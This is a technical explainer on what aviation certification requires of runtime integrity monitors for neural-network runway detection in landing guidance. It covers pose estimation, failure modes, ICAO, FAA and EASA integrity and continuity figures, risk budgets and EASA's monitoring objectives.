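# Learned perception in aircraft landing guidance: what certification requires of runtime integrity monitoring

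## What does a learned perception component do during a landing?

During a landing, a learned perception component, usually a neural network trained on images, locates the runway. Other software uses that location to calculate the aircraft's *pose* (its position and orientation relative to the runway), which determines the steering cues for a pilot or an autopilot. Such a network can be badly wrong without any sign of it, and aviation authorities accept a landing aid only if it warns in time when its output may be dangerously wrong. A learned component therefore needs a *monitor*, a function that runs during flight and rejects or flags outputs that may be wrong.

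### How aircraft find the runway today

In cloud or darkness, pilots fly an instrument approach, a fixed series of manoeuvres, guided by instruments, that brings the aircraft to a point from which it can land. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, describes the final segment of a precision approach as starting about 7 nautical miles (13 km) from the runway threshold and ending at the decision altitude. In the basic version, this altitude is 200 feet (61 m) above the ground. If the crew cannot see the runway by then, they climb away, which is called a missed approach.

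Guidance down to that point traditionally comes from the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio transmitters at the runway. The localizer marks the line of the runway, and the glide slope marks a descent path of about 3 degrees. A receiver on board turns the signals into left-right and up-down deviations, which a pilot reads from two needles and an autopilot can follow directly. But AINonline (2019) noted that only a limited number of runways have the ILS that airliners need for automatic landing, and that some runways have an ILS in one direction only.

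Satellite navigation needs less equipment at each airport. For precision approaches, it relies on correction signals from other satellites or a ground station. According to Thys and colleagues, authorities are reducing the older radio aids to a minimum network for use during large satellite outages, so approaches increasingly depend on satellites. But jammers can drown out satellite signals, and spoofers can counterfeit them.

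A camera is immune to both, and it needs no transmitter at the airport. The second advantage interested Airbus early on, and Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* argues that aircraft meant to land almost anywhere cannot count on navigation equipment at every airport. Many airliners already carry cameras to help pilots see, but Thys and colleagues observe that these rarely earn "operational credit", which is permission to fly an operation that relies on them.

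### One image, from lens to autopilot

Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) describe an Airbus system in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, with enough detail to show how it processes a single image. They trained and tested its network on more than a million real images from onboard cameras, in sequences that each run from about 6,000 m out to touchdown.

The network first marks the four corners of every runway it finds. Corners make good *keypoints* (features of known location) because aeronautical databases list their coordinates. The Airbus network also draws an ellipse around each corner to show the uncertainty in its position, and the software can discard corners whose ellipses are too large. Other designs find the runway and its corners in separate steps. The pipeline in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) first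 crops the runway out of the image and then looks for corners in the crop, so a bad crop makes every later step unreliable.

Next comes the pose solver. It guesses a pose, calculates where the corners would appear to a camera in that pose, compares them with the corners the network marked, and adjusts the guess until the mismatch is as small as possible. In symbols, it looks for the rotation R and position t that minimise

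Σₖ (yₖ − π(Xₖ, R, t))ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (yₖ − π(Xₖ, R, t)),

where yₖ is the marked position of corner k in the image, Xₖ its known position on the ground, π the camera's projection, and Cₖ the uncertainty of that corner. A vague corner therefore counts for less. If the aircraft's inertial sensors supply the orientation, only the position remains unknown, and two corners can be enough.

The geometry is unforgiving at long range. Take a runway 45 m wide and a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. From 3,000 m the runway is 30 pixels wide, and misjudging that width by one pixel shifts the estimated distance by about 100 m. From 6,000 m the same slip costs about 400 m. A real solver also uses the runway's length and shape, but the trend holds. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, ran a comparable chain on 1,000 images from a public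 dataset and measured a median position error of about 200 m, or 5.9%. When they fed the solver the true corners instead, the median fell to about 70 m, so most of the error came from the network's corners. (Their figure lumps all three directions together. An aircraft tolerates far more error along its path than sideways or in height.)

A Kalman filter then blends each new position with a prediction from the aircraft's other sensors, weighting the two by their stated uncertainties, so an accurate uncertainty matters about as much as an accurate position. Suppose the prediction's uncertainty is 10 m and the camera's stated uncertainty is 5 m. The camera's weight is 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.8. If the camera's position is actually 60 m off, the error shifts the filter's estimate by 48 m. With a stated uncertainty of 60 m, the same error would have shifted the estimate by less than 2 m.

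The filter outputs a smooth estimate of the aircraft's position. The system can easily convert this estimate into the deviations that an ILS provides, which go to a display or to the autopilot.

### How the chain goes wrong

A simple example of failure is one misplaced feature. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which the network placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. The solver still returns a pose, because it always returns the best fit it can find. But no real viewpoint would make the runway look that way, so a mismatch remains between the pose and the predicted features, and a monitor can use it as a warning.

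Confusing one runway with another is a worse error. Large airports have parallel runways, and some of the Airbus images show three runways at once. If the network accurately marks the left-hand runway but the solver uses the coordinates of a similar one on the right, all four corners agree with each other, and the position is off by the distance between the runways. Thys and colleagues name this error and pairing a landmark with the wrong coordinates as the main sources of dangerous bias in camera measurements. The chain that Theau and Ducoffe tested keeps the candidate with the highest confidence score, which doesn't take into account which runway the controller assigned.

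Changes in light and aircraft motion can also increase the error. Theau and Ducoffe searched for the combinations of camera roll (standing in for turbulence and banking) and contrast (for cloud and glare) that most degraded their chain's accuracy. With roll limited to 10 degrees and contrast to between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, two seconds of computing per image was enough to find combinations that pushed the median error past 1,000 m. These are worst cases on 100 images, and rescaling contrast is a crude substitute for sun shining into a lens. They also scored a total failure to find the runway as an error of 5,000 m, so some of the reported error may come from missed detections, which have very different safety implications from wrong estimates.

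Close to the ground, some of the runway's corners may leave the camera's view or be hidden behind something. Four corners give eight image coordinates for six unknowns, three of position and three of orientation. Three corners give only six coordinates, which leaves none to check the answer with. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) cites this loss of redundancy, which can cause the solver to fail outright, as a reason to detect the runway's lines as well.

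In fog, a network's position estimate and its uncertainty estimate can fail together. Klushyn and colleagues ran their network on a foggy landing at Charlotte, in conditions unlike those in its training images. The network failed in several frames, and its uncertainty ellipses did not consistently grow when it did. It had learned to estimate uncertainty from its errors on familiar images, which are a poor guide to its errors on an *out-of-distribution (OOD) input*, an image unlike the ones it trained on. Valentin and colleagues give the same warning about their own design. The Kalman filter cannot detect that an ellipse is too small, so it treats the position estimate as more accurate than it is.

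### The vocabulary of integrity, on one approach

In this example, a cargo aircraft is approaching a runway that has no instrument landing system (ILS). Someone is jamming the satellite signals, so the autopilot is following guidance from the camera chain. The example's numbers are illustrative and don't come from regulations.

More than 40 m off the centreline could end in an accident, so 40 m is the *alert limit*, the largest error tolerable for the operation. Nobody on board knows the true error. What the system can compute is a *protection level*: a bound on the error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault is undetected. As long as this bound stays under 40 m and the monitor finds nothing else suspicious, the system presents its guidance as usable. Otherwise it must warn, and within the *time to alert*, the longest time allowed between the start of a dangerous error and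 the warning. Say that is five seconds. Four things can then happen:

| True error | Protection level | What the system does | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 25 m | Keeps guiding | Normal operation |
| 12 m | 55 m | Warns | False alarm |
| 48 m | 55 m | Warns | Correct alert |
| 48 m | 25 m | Keeps guiding | Missed detection |

A *false alarm* is a rejection or alert when the output was acceptable. A *missed detection* is a dangerous error that the monitor lets through. The crew or autopilot then receives *hazardously misleading information*, which is an output that the system presents as usable even though its error exceeds the alert limit. *Integrity* is the trust that a navigation output deserves, including the system's ability to warn in time when the output should not be used. It is measured by the *integrity risk*, the probability, per approach or per unit of time, of a dangerous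 error without a timely warning.

A false alarm over a harmless 12 m error makes the cargo crew abandon a good approach. *Continuity* is the probability that guidance available at the start of an operation is not lost before its end, and every false alarm reduces it. *Availability* is the share of time in which the system can be used. If fog hides this runway on one day in five, availability cannot exceed 80%, however good the monitor is. In the scheme that Thys and colleagues follow, a loss counts against continuity only if it happens in the last 15 seconds of an approach, so an earlier satellite outage counts against availability instead.

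Whether the network should have coped with the fog depends on its *operational design domain (ODD)*, the conditions under which it is designed to work. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, define an ODD for runway detection. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the weather must be clear, it must be daytime, and the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 3 nautical miles to 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 m) from the runway, with limits on path angles and on the aircraft's tilt. Fog and night are outside this ODD. Even inside it, the network may encounter images unlike any in its training set, such as a runway with an oddly coloured surface on a sunny day.

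A function's *development assurance level (DAL)* is the rigour required in its development, from A (highest) to E, based on the harm its failure could do. A camera chain that steers the cargo aircraft to the ground with nobody checking should have a level near A, but the same chain would have a lower level if it only helped a pilot pick out the runway earlier.

### Why tests against written requirements fit a network badly

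Engineers assure ordinary flight software by writing down what each piece must do, writing code to match, and testing the code against each requirement. For example, a specification might require a warning flag whenever a radio signal drops below a certain strength. A tester can try one strength just above the threshold and one just below, then infer how the software handles every other strength.

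The requirement "find the corners of the runway" cannot be broken down like this. Nobody can specify in pixels what a corner looks like in every season and every light, and Dario and colleagues point out that this is usually why engineers turn to a learned model. Acubed similarly calls the older alternative, hand-written vision rules, too brittle. Example images replace the missing specification, but they leave gaps. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels holds about 25 million bits, so even a million images are a thin sample of what a camera might deliver, and a correct result on one image guarantees little about the next.

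The usual measures of thorough testing also work poorly for a neural network. It performs largely the same multiplications on every image, so a single picture can exercise nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing. Rules about its internal values don't help much either because, as Dario and colleagues note, those values are opaque from the standpoint of system safety. Even a deliberate search for failures can miss them. Theau and Ducoffe found that a standard gradient-based attack, which follows the slope of the error towards worse cases, got stuck and often did worse than random sampling, so a developer who trusted it would have overestimated the chain's robustness. Outsiders find these systems even harder to assess because, according to *LARD 2.0* (2026), published landing systems typically rely on proprietary images or a single simulator and rarely set out their ODD in detail.

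### Advising a pilot or steering the aircraft

How much this matters depends on who acts on the output. In advisory use, the output appears on a display, and the pilot weighs it against the other instruments and the view outside. The Swiss company Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied a system in this role. AVweb (2022) describes it as pilot assistance and a backup to GPS in small aircraft, although the title of the FAA's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) refers to automatic landing. A false alarm in advisory use is mostly a nuisance, provided the pilot has another source of guidance.

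In automatic use, the autopilot acts on the estimate immediately. The German C2Land project has flown experiments towards this, combining camera, inertial and uncorrected satellite data, and *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) presents a prototype in a flight simulator. Because no pilot weighs each cue, the monitor has to detect a bad estimate within the time to alert. A false alarm removes the guidance the autopilot was following.

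Pilots cannot be relied on to correct misleading guidance. In the conventional risk budget that Thys and colleagues set out, the crew is assumed to reduce the danger of lost guidance by a factor of 2,000, but that of misleading guidance by a factor of only seven. A crew that loses its guidance in the last seconds can often land by eye, but if the needle is steady and plausible but wrong, the crew may not know that there is anything to correct.

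## What integrity and continuity figures must landing guidance meet?

The figures come from two sets of rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the required performance of the signals that guide an aircraft to the runway. Aviation authorities such as the FAA limit how often onboard equipment may fail, depending on how much harm a failure could do. ICAO wrote its figures for radio and satellite guidance, so the developer of a camera chain has to work out which of them apply.

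### The figures for radio and satellite guidance

The basic precision approach, Category I, goes down to 200 feet. Category II continues to 100 feet (30 m), and Category III goes lower, often to an automatic landing. The figures below come from ICAO's *Annex 10, Aeronautical Telecommunications, Volume I, Radio Navigation Aids* (2018). The annex states them as probabilities of success, such as 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the table shows the matching probabilities of failure.

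| | Satellite, Category I | ILS, Category I | ILS, Category II | ILS, Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity risk | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per landing, each transmitter | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing, each transmitter | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing, each transmitter |
| Continuity risk | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 s | 4 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 s, each transmitter | 2 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 s, each transmitter | 2 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 s, each transmitter |
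| Time to alert | 6 s | Localizer 10 s, glide path 6 s | Localizer 5 s, glide path 2 s | Localizer 2 s, glide path 2 s |
| Sideways limit | 40 m | 10.5 m at the threshold | 7.5 m at the threshold | 6 m at the threshold |
| Vertical limit | 10 m to 35 m | Path 7.5% too shallow or 10% too steep | Same as Category I | Same as Category I |

ICAO grades the integrity and continuity of the localizer and the glide path (its name for the glide slope) separately, from Level 1 to Level 4. The table uses Level 2 for Category I, and ICAO recommends these figures but does not require them. It uses Level 3 for Categories II and III, which is the minimum in the Philippine aviation authority's version of the rules (CAAP, 2023). A Level 4 localizer must meet the same continuity risk over 30 seconds instead of 15, because an aircraft may also depend on it along the runway.

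The risks for the two Category I ILS transmitters add up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ for integrity and 8 × 10⁻⁶ for continuity, exactly the satellite figures. Satellite guidance therefore has to be about as trustworthy as the ILS it replaces. ICAO keeps both probabilities even for the simplest satellite approach with vertical guidance, but relaxes the vertical alert limit to 50 m and the time to alert to 10 seconds.

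The two rows of limits apply to different quantities. The satellite limits are alert limits on the aircraft's calculated position, whereas the ILS limits apply to the beam. If the beam drifts past its limit, a ground monitor must shut the transmitter down. The onboard receiver adds further error. At 200 feet on a 3-degree path, the beam may drift about 4.6 m low or 6.1 m high. The satellite limit is looser, but setting it above 10 m requires a safety analysis specific to the system.

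An airliner on approach covers about 70 m each second. It flies 420 m and descends 22 m during a six-second time to alert, compared with 140 m and 7 m during a two-second one. For the ILS, ICAO counts the total time outside the limits, so the count does not reset if the transmitter briefly returns within them. Guidance must also stop if the monitor fails. Both provisions would suit a camera chain, whose errors can appear and disappear from one image to the next.

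The table's figures come from the seventh edition of the annex, with amendments up to 2020. The current text, according to ICAO's *Annex 10* (2026), is the eighth edition of July 2023 with Amendment 95. That amendment rewrites the definitions of area navigation and applies from 26 November 2026, according to *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), from Fiji's aviation authority (CAAF). The larger revision planned for 2023, described in ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume I* (2021), added new satellite constellations and frequencies. Thys and colleagues, who cite the 2023 edition, still use 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. The remaining figures, especially those for the ILS, need checking against the eighth edition before anyone designs to them.

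### Why the units must not be mixed

The table uses three units of exposure (an approach, a landing and a period of 15 seconds), and the rules for onboard equipment use a fourth, the flight hour. The figures for the same equipment can differ greatly depending on the unit.

If a landing aid has an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach and an approach lasts 150 seconds, as Thys and colleagues assume, then 24 approaches would fill an hour and the risk is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of approach. An airliner that makes one approach per flight has a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour on a two-hour flight and 10⁻⁸ on a ten-hour flight. A training aircraft that flies six approaches an hour has a risk of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, so an applicant who treated "10⁻⁷ per approach" and "10⁻⁷ per flight hour" as the same requirement would understate the training aircraft's risk by a factor of six.

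Risk per approach also differs from risk per landing, because some approaches end in a go-around. If one in five approaches using a camera chain ends that way, a risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach becomes 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per landing. The difference is larger for continuity. Thys and colleagues allow 8 × 10⁻⁵ per approach for outside disturbances, which is ten times the ICAO figure for 15 seconds, because 150 seconds contain ten such periods. They do this even though their scheme counts only losses in the last 15 seconds. Each of these figures is therefore usable only with its time window.

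ICAO states in a note to its satellite table that the Category I continuity figure is an average over time. The integrity figure has no such note and applies "in any approach". Read strictly, this means that each approach the system accepts must meet the integrity figure in that day's conditions. Safe approaches under an overcast sky therefore cannot compensate for a camera that is dangerous in low sun.

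### What the system safety rules add

ICAO's figures describe the signal outside the aircraft. For the equipment inside a large aeroplane, the guidance is the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B and its European counterpart, AMC 25.1309. Both start from a *failure condition*, which is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, whatever the cause. "The autopilot follows a false centreline below 100 feet" is a failure condition, and a cracked lens or a misplaced runway corner is a possible cause. The worse the effect, the rarer it has to be:

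| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Large aeroplane, per flight hour | Simplest small aeroplane, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |

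A *minor* class, below these, covers effects that a crew can easily handle. The last column follows the FAA's AC 23.1309-1E for aeroplanes that have a single piston engine and weigh up to 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg). Heavier and more complex small aeroplanes face stricter limits, and commuter aircraft must meet the same 10⁻⁹ limit as airliners. The FAA accepts looser limits for light aircraft partly because pilot error causes so many of their accidents. Better instruments could prevent some of these accidents, but few owners could afford them if the instruments had to meet airliner standards.

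To get a figure per flight hour, an applicant calculates the probability of a failure for an average flight and divides it by the flight's length. A risk that exists only in the last two minutes therefore gives a lower hourly figure on a long flight than on a short one.

In a large aeroplane, a single failure must also never cause a catastrophic failure condition, however improbable that failure is. A network that steers the aircraft to touchdown without an independent check is hard to reconcile with this rule. A monitor is the obvious remedy, provided that the same fault cannot disable both the network and the monitor.

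A learned component fits badly into the arithmetic, though. The guidance assigns probabilities to random hardware failures, such as a processor burning out, but not to software mistakes. For software it requires rigorous development, graded by the DAL, on the view that nobody can credibly calculate the chance of an undiscovered design mistake. A network can misplace a corner without any hardware failure or faulty line of code. A developer can at least try to measure how often this happens, but the rules have no ready-made place for that rate.

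### The touchdown limits for automatic landing

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, limits where an aircraft's wheels may touch down when the autopilot lands it. Under CS-AWO, EASA's certification rules for all-weather operations, the aircraft must touch down between 60 m and 823 m past the threshold, with its outermost wheels no more than 21 m from the centreline. The 21 m limit assumes a runway 45 m wide, so it leaves at least 1.5 m of paving between the wheels and the runway edge.

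Exceeding any of these limits must be "improbable". The accompanying guidance sets this at about one landing in a million when wind, weight and all other variables vary normally, and about one in 100,000 when one of them is at its worst permitted value. The FAA's AC 120-28D (1999) uses the same touchdown limits with a probability of one in a million. These probabilities apply to a system in working order, and the risk from failures is additional.

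These limits show that the Category I alert limit is too loose for an automatic landing. An aircraft 40 m to one side of the centreline would miss a 45 m wide runway. The limit is acceptable in Category I only because a pilot looks out at 200 feet and either corrects the error or climbs away.

They also apply to the sum of all sideways errors. Suppose the outermost wheels are 5 m from the middle of the aircraft, which leaves 16 m for error. If the total sideways error follows a bell curve, staying within 16 m on all but one landing in a million requires a standard deviation of about 3.3 m. If the autopilot and the wind together contribute a standard deviation of 2.5 m, the camera may contribute only about 2.1 m, because the standard deviations of independent errors add as squares (2.5² + 2.1² ≈ 3.3²). Satellite guidance for Category I must be accurate to within 16 m horizontally 95% of the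 time.

### An integrity budget

A target such as 10⁻⁷ per approach says nothing yet about how good the network or its monitor must be. For that, an engineer divides the risk among its causes:

integrity risk ≈ P(dangerous fault) × P(monitor misses it) + P(dangerous noise)

A dangerous fault is an abnormal error, such as a corner placed on the wrong runway, that pushes the calculated position beyond the alert limit. Noise is the ordinary scatter in the measurements, which very occasionally adds up to a dangerous error although nothing is wrong. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write the sum out in full for a camera that measures runway keypoints:

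Σₛ P(Hₛ) × P(error > ℓ and no alarm | Hₛ) ≤ I − P₀

Each Hₛ is a hypothesis about the image, such as that no corner is faulty or that the first corner is. The alert limit is ℓ, and I is the total integrity risk allowed. P₀ is the risk set aside for fault combinations so rare that the monitor doesn't check for them.

Now suppose the network gives a dangerous position in 1 of 1,000 approaches and the target is 10⁻⁷ per approach. Leaving noise aside, the monitor may miss at most 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ of these faults, or 1 in 10,000. Other inputs give very different answers:

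| Target per approach | Approaches with a dangerous fault | Faults the monitor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Cutting the network's fault rate tenfold reduces the risk as much as cutting the monitor's miss rate tenfold, so a developer can work on whichever is easier to improve and prove. Noise also adds to the risk, which leaves less of the target for missed faults. If noise takes up a fifth of the target, the monitor in the second row may miss only 1 fault in 12,500.

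The inputs also depend on each other. Tightening the alert limit from 40 m to 10 m turns many previously harmless errors into dangerous faults, so the fault rate rises even though the network is unchanged. Similarly, if the time to alert is limited to six seconds, a monitor that takes ten seconds to catch each fault counts as missing every fault.

The easiest mistake is to test the monitor on faults that don't represent those in service. Suppose it misses 1 in 10,000 faults in a test set recorded entirely in clear weather. If 1% of the faults in service happen in haze that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, its overall miss rate is about 1 in 100, and the integrity risk is 10⁻⁵ per approach, a hundred times the target. The Airbus network's landing in fog at Charlotte shows that this concern is realistic.

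Thys and colleagues worked out such a budget for a camera that takes over when satellite guidance fails during a Category I approach. They start from one aircraft lost in 10⁸ approaches. Assuming ten incidents for each such accident, they allow 10⁻⁷ incidents per approach, split equally between integrity and continuity. They then multiply the integrity share by a crew factor of seven and the continuity share by one of 2,000, which gives the navigation system limits per approach of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for integrity and 10⁻⁴ for continuity. They assign 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the integrity risk to disturbances from outside the aircraft, which the monitor has to catch.

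The article allocates 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the 2 × 10⁻⁷ total to noise. It prints the share for camera faults as 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but this is probably a misprint for 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, since the two shares should add up to the total. The article assumes a fault in 1.6 of every 10,000 approaches, so the corrected share lets the monitor miss 1 fault in 1,000. The printed share would allow only 1 in 10,000.

The fault rate is the least certain number in this budget. Thys and colleagues used a slightly more conservative value than the 10⁻⁴ earlier researchers had suggested, and they acknowledge that the true rate is hard to establish because cameras lack the decades of service history that satellite receivers have. If a real network produced a dangerous fault in 1 of 100 approaches, their monitor would be allowed to miss only about 1 fault in 60,000.

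### Where figures for a camera would come from

ICAO's list of the aids that the annex covers includes the ILS, satellite navigation and several kinds of radio beacon, but not cameras. No authority appears to have published integrity and continuity figures for camera guidance, so researchers tend to use the satellite figures, as Thys and colleagues do. These are a sensible starting point for a camera that replaces satellite guidance down to 200 feet, but a poor one for a camera that lands the aircraft.

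An applicant can instead derive the figures from a hazard assessment. The applicant first describes what the system does and who acts on its output, then works out what would happen if the guidance disappeared or was wrong without warning. Each outcome falls into a failure-condition class, which sets a probability per flight hour. The applicant converts that into a probability per landing and divides it among the possible causes.

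If the camera steers the cargo aircraft from the earlier example to the ground with nobody checking, wrong guidance near the ground could destroy the aircraft. The failure condition is therefore catastrophic, and the limit is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For an average flight of two hours with one landing, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. If the applicant reserves half of that for the autopilot and other causes, 10⁻⁹ per landing remains for the camera chain. If a dangerous fault occurs in 1 of 1,000 approaches, the monitor may miss at most one in a million of those faults.

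Put the same chain in a single-engine piston aeroplane that flies for an hour at a time. The catastrophic limit is now 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, half of it is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per landing, and the monitor may miss 1 fault in 2,000. Or leave it in the cargo aircraft but only show its output to a pilot who has other guidance. If the authority accepts that a misleading display is then no worse than major, the camera's half comes to 10⁻⁵ per landing, and the monitor may miss 1 fault in 100. The network is identical in all three cases, yet the demand on the monitor varies by a factor of 10,000. (The applicant can count the pilot only once. If the milder class already assumes that the pilot notices errors, a further crew factor of seven would count the same vigilance twice.)

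The alert limit and the time to alert must be derived separately. For an automatic landing, the lateral alert limit depends on the width of the runway and, during the descent, also on the nearest obstacles. The time to alert depends on how fast a false position can pull the aircraft off course. If the autopilot can steer toward a false centreline at 3 m per second and there are 12 m to spare, the warning must come in less than four seconds to leave the aircraft time to climb away.

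Continuity depends even more directly on the camera's role. As the only source of guidance, the camera would have to meet the full requirement, which Thys and colleagues put at 8 × 10⁻⁵ per approach for outside disturbances. As a backup, it is needed only when satellite guidance fails. Thys and colleagues allow that to happen in 1 of 1,000 approaches, so the camera may be unusable in 8 of 100. They expect bad weather alone to account for 5 of those, which leaves the rest for false alarms. The backup camera must still meet the full integrity requirement of 2 × 10⁻⁷, although it will seldom be in use, because nobody can know in advance which approach will need it.

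Deriving a budget also requires deciding how to classify a network's mistakes. Thys and colleagues separate equipment failures, which the manufacturer must make rare enough to certify, from disturbances in the scene, which the monitor must catch. They assume that a measurement is correct as long as the camera and the processing work properly. This is false for a learned component, since the network can run exactly as designed on a clear image and still misplace a corner. Such mistakes are hard to classify even in their own lists, which put "feature detection errors" among the equipment failures but picking a landmark on the wrong runway among the disturbances. They expect equipment failures to be as rare as 10⁻⁹ per approach, or at most to fit within the 10⁻⁷ already set aside for the aircraft's other equipment, and their monitor doesn't look for these failures. An applicant who counted the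 network's mistakes as equipment failures would therefore have to prove that rarity for the network alone, with no help from the monitor.

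## What do EASA, the FAA and the standards bodies ask for?

A risk budget may allow the monitor to miss only 1 dangerous fault in 10,000. The developer then needs an authority to accept that figure and the evidence for it. EASA expects a learned component to have monitors and describes what they should watch, but its monitoring objectives specify no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The FAA settles such questions one project at a time. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard that both authorities could recognise, but the plan for its first release excludes the most critical functions.

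### EASA's concept paper and its limits

EASA's most detailed guidance is a 283-page concept paper on machine learning. The latest final version, Issue 2, dates from March 2024. EASA presents it as "a first set of usable objectives", not as a rule, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. For many of the objectives, the paper includes an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's current idea of how an applicant could meet them.

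The objectives can still become binding on an individual project. When an aircraft has a feature that the certification rules do not cover, EASA can write a *special condition*, an extra requirement for that project. In its AI roadmap, EASA reports that it already applies its concept papers this way.

Issue 2 covers only Level 1 and Level 2 systems, which leave a human in charge. At Level 1, the system informs or advises. At Level 2, it can decide and act, but a person can intervene in every action. At Level 3, a person can override the system only in limited cases, or nobody is there to do so. In one of EASA's examples, a system that decides at the decision height whether to land or go around is Level 2 if the pilot can monitor and overrule it. A runway outline on a display would be Level 1, and the cargo aircraft that lands with nobody checking would be Level 3.

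The limit on criticality is even more restrictive, because EASA will initially reject any learned component that contains an item at DAL A or B. EASA calls such a component an "AI/ML constituent", meaning the trained model plus the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Catastrophic failure conditions normally require level A and hazardous ones level B, so a learned component at level C is suited to functions whose failure is no worse than major. Of the examples in the previous section, only the camera that shows guidance to a pilot who also has other sources clearly qualifies.

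The rules for conventional systems may offer a way around this limit, because they let a designer split a critical function between independent parts and develop one of them less rigorously. In principle, the network could stay at level C if a monitor made of ordinary software, developed to level A, stopped its dangerous outputs. EASA does not allow reduced levels inside the learned component, so the monitor would probably have to sit outside it, and most of the safety case would then depend on the monitor.

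### EASA's monitoring objectives, clause by clause

The objectives relevant to monitoring come from the safety assessment (SA), explainability (EXP) and safety risk mitigation (SRM) parts of the concept paper. The last column gives an example for a camera landing system.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| SA-01 | Assess safety, including inputs outside the ODD and sources of uncertainty | Work out what happens if fog covers the runway at 300 feet |
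| SA-02 | Identify the data to record for safety assessment in service | Keep the images and poses from rejected frames |
| SA-03 | Set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods | Investigate if rejections at one airport double within a month |
| EXP-04 | Provide an indication of confidence in the output | Draw an uncertainty ellipse around each corner |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are inside the ODD | Check distance and daylight, and compare the image with the training images |
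| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs are within performance limits | Reject a pose that does not fit the runway's shape |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence is at the specified level | Discard corners with very large ellipses |
| EXP-08, EXP-09 | Record the monitors' results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour | Store images, corners, poses and alerts |
| SRM-01, SRM-02 | Decide whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection, and add it | Cut off the camera guidance and return to another source |

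For SA-01, EASA expects "monitoring capabilities to detect that the input data is outside" the ODD. It also expects functions that cope with such inputs, and lets the applicant combine these means. The *operational domain* is the set of conditions in which the whole system is designed to work. If a landing system also has an ILS receiver, fog could be outside the camera's ODD but inside the system's operational domain. The system could then reject the camera's output and continue with the ILS. Outside the operational domain, the system can no longer perform its function, so EASA expects an alert and a procedure that keeps the aircraft safe.

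EXP-05 applies to both the range and the distribution of the inputs. A range check is simple when the input is a number, such as the distance to the runway. Checking the distribution is harder, because an unfamiliar image can satisfy every listed limit. EASA acknowledges that monitoring is much more complicated for images and suggests an out-of-distribution (OOD) discriminator, which detects unfamiliar inputs and which EASA studied with Daedalean.

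The objectives on uncertainty distinguish between *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Sensor noise and slightly misplaced labels cause aleatory uncertainty. A training set with no snow-covered runways causes epistemic uncertainty if the ODD includes snow. Adding suitable images can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but some sensor noise will always remain. The applicant should classify each source of uncertainty and account for the aleatory ones "in a way that does not compromise safety". For epistemic uncertainty, EASA relies on the process for developing and testing the network.

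A confidence indication is not enough on its own. In the foggy landing at Charlotte, the Airbus network's uncertainty ellipses did not reliably grow when it failed, so a check on confidence alone, as in EXP-07, could have missed the bad corner estimates. The input check in EXP-05 and the output check in EXP-06 matter most in such cases, provided that they do not depend on the same ellipses.

EASA also warns against assuming that duplicating a function makes it more reliable, and expects applicants who do so to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. Two networks trained on the same clear-weather images could easily both identify the same wrong runway in haze.

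### From test results to a failure probability

When the safety assessment needs a number, EASA wants the network's test results to give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur. The difficulty is that a network usually does worse on new images than on those its developers used. EASA calls the difference the *generalisation gap* and asks applicants to add a margin for it:

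error rate in service ≤ error rate on the developer's data + generalisation gap

Suppose the network produces a dangerous position in 1 of 1,000 recorded approaches, and the applicant can show only that the rate in operation is at most 2 in 1,000 higher. The safety assessment should then assume 3 in 1,000. To meet a target of 10⁻⁷ per approach, the monitor may miss only 1 fault in 30,000, whereas the recorded rate alone would allow 1 in 10,000.

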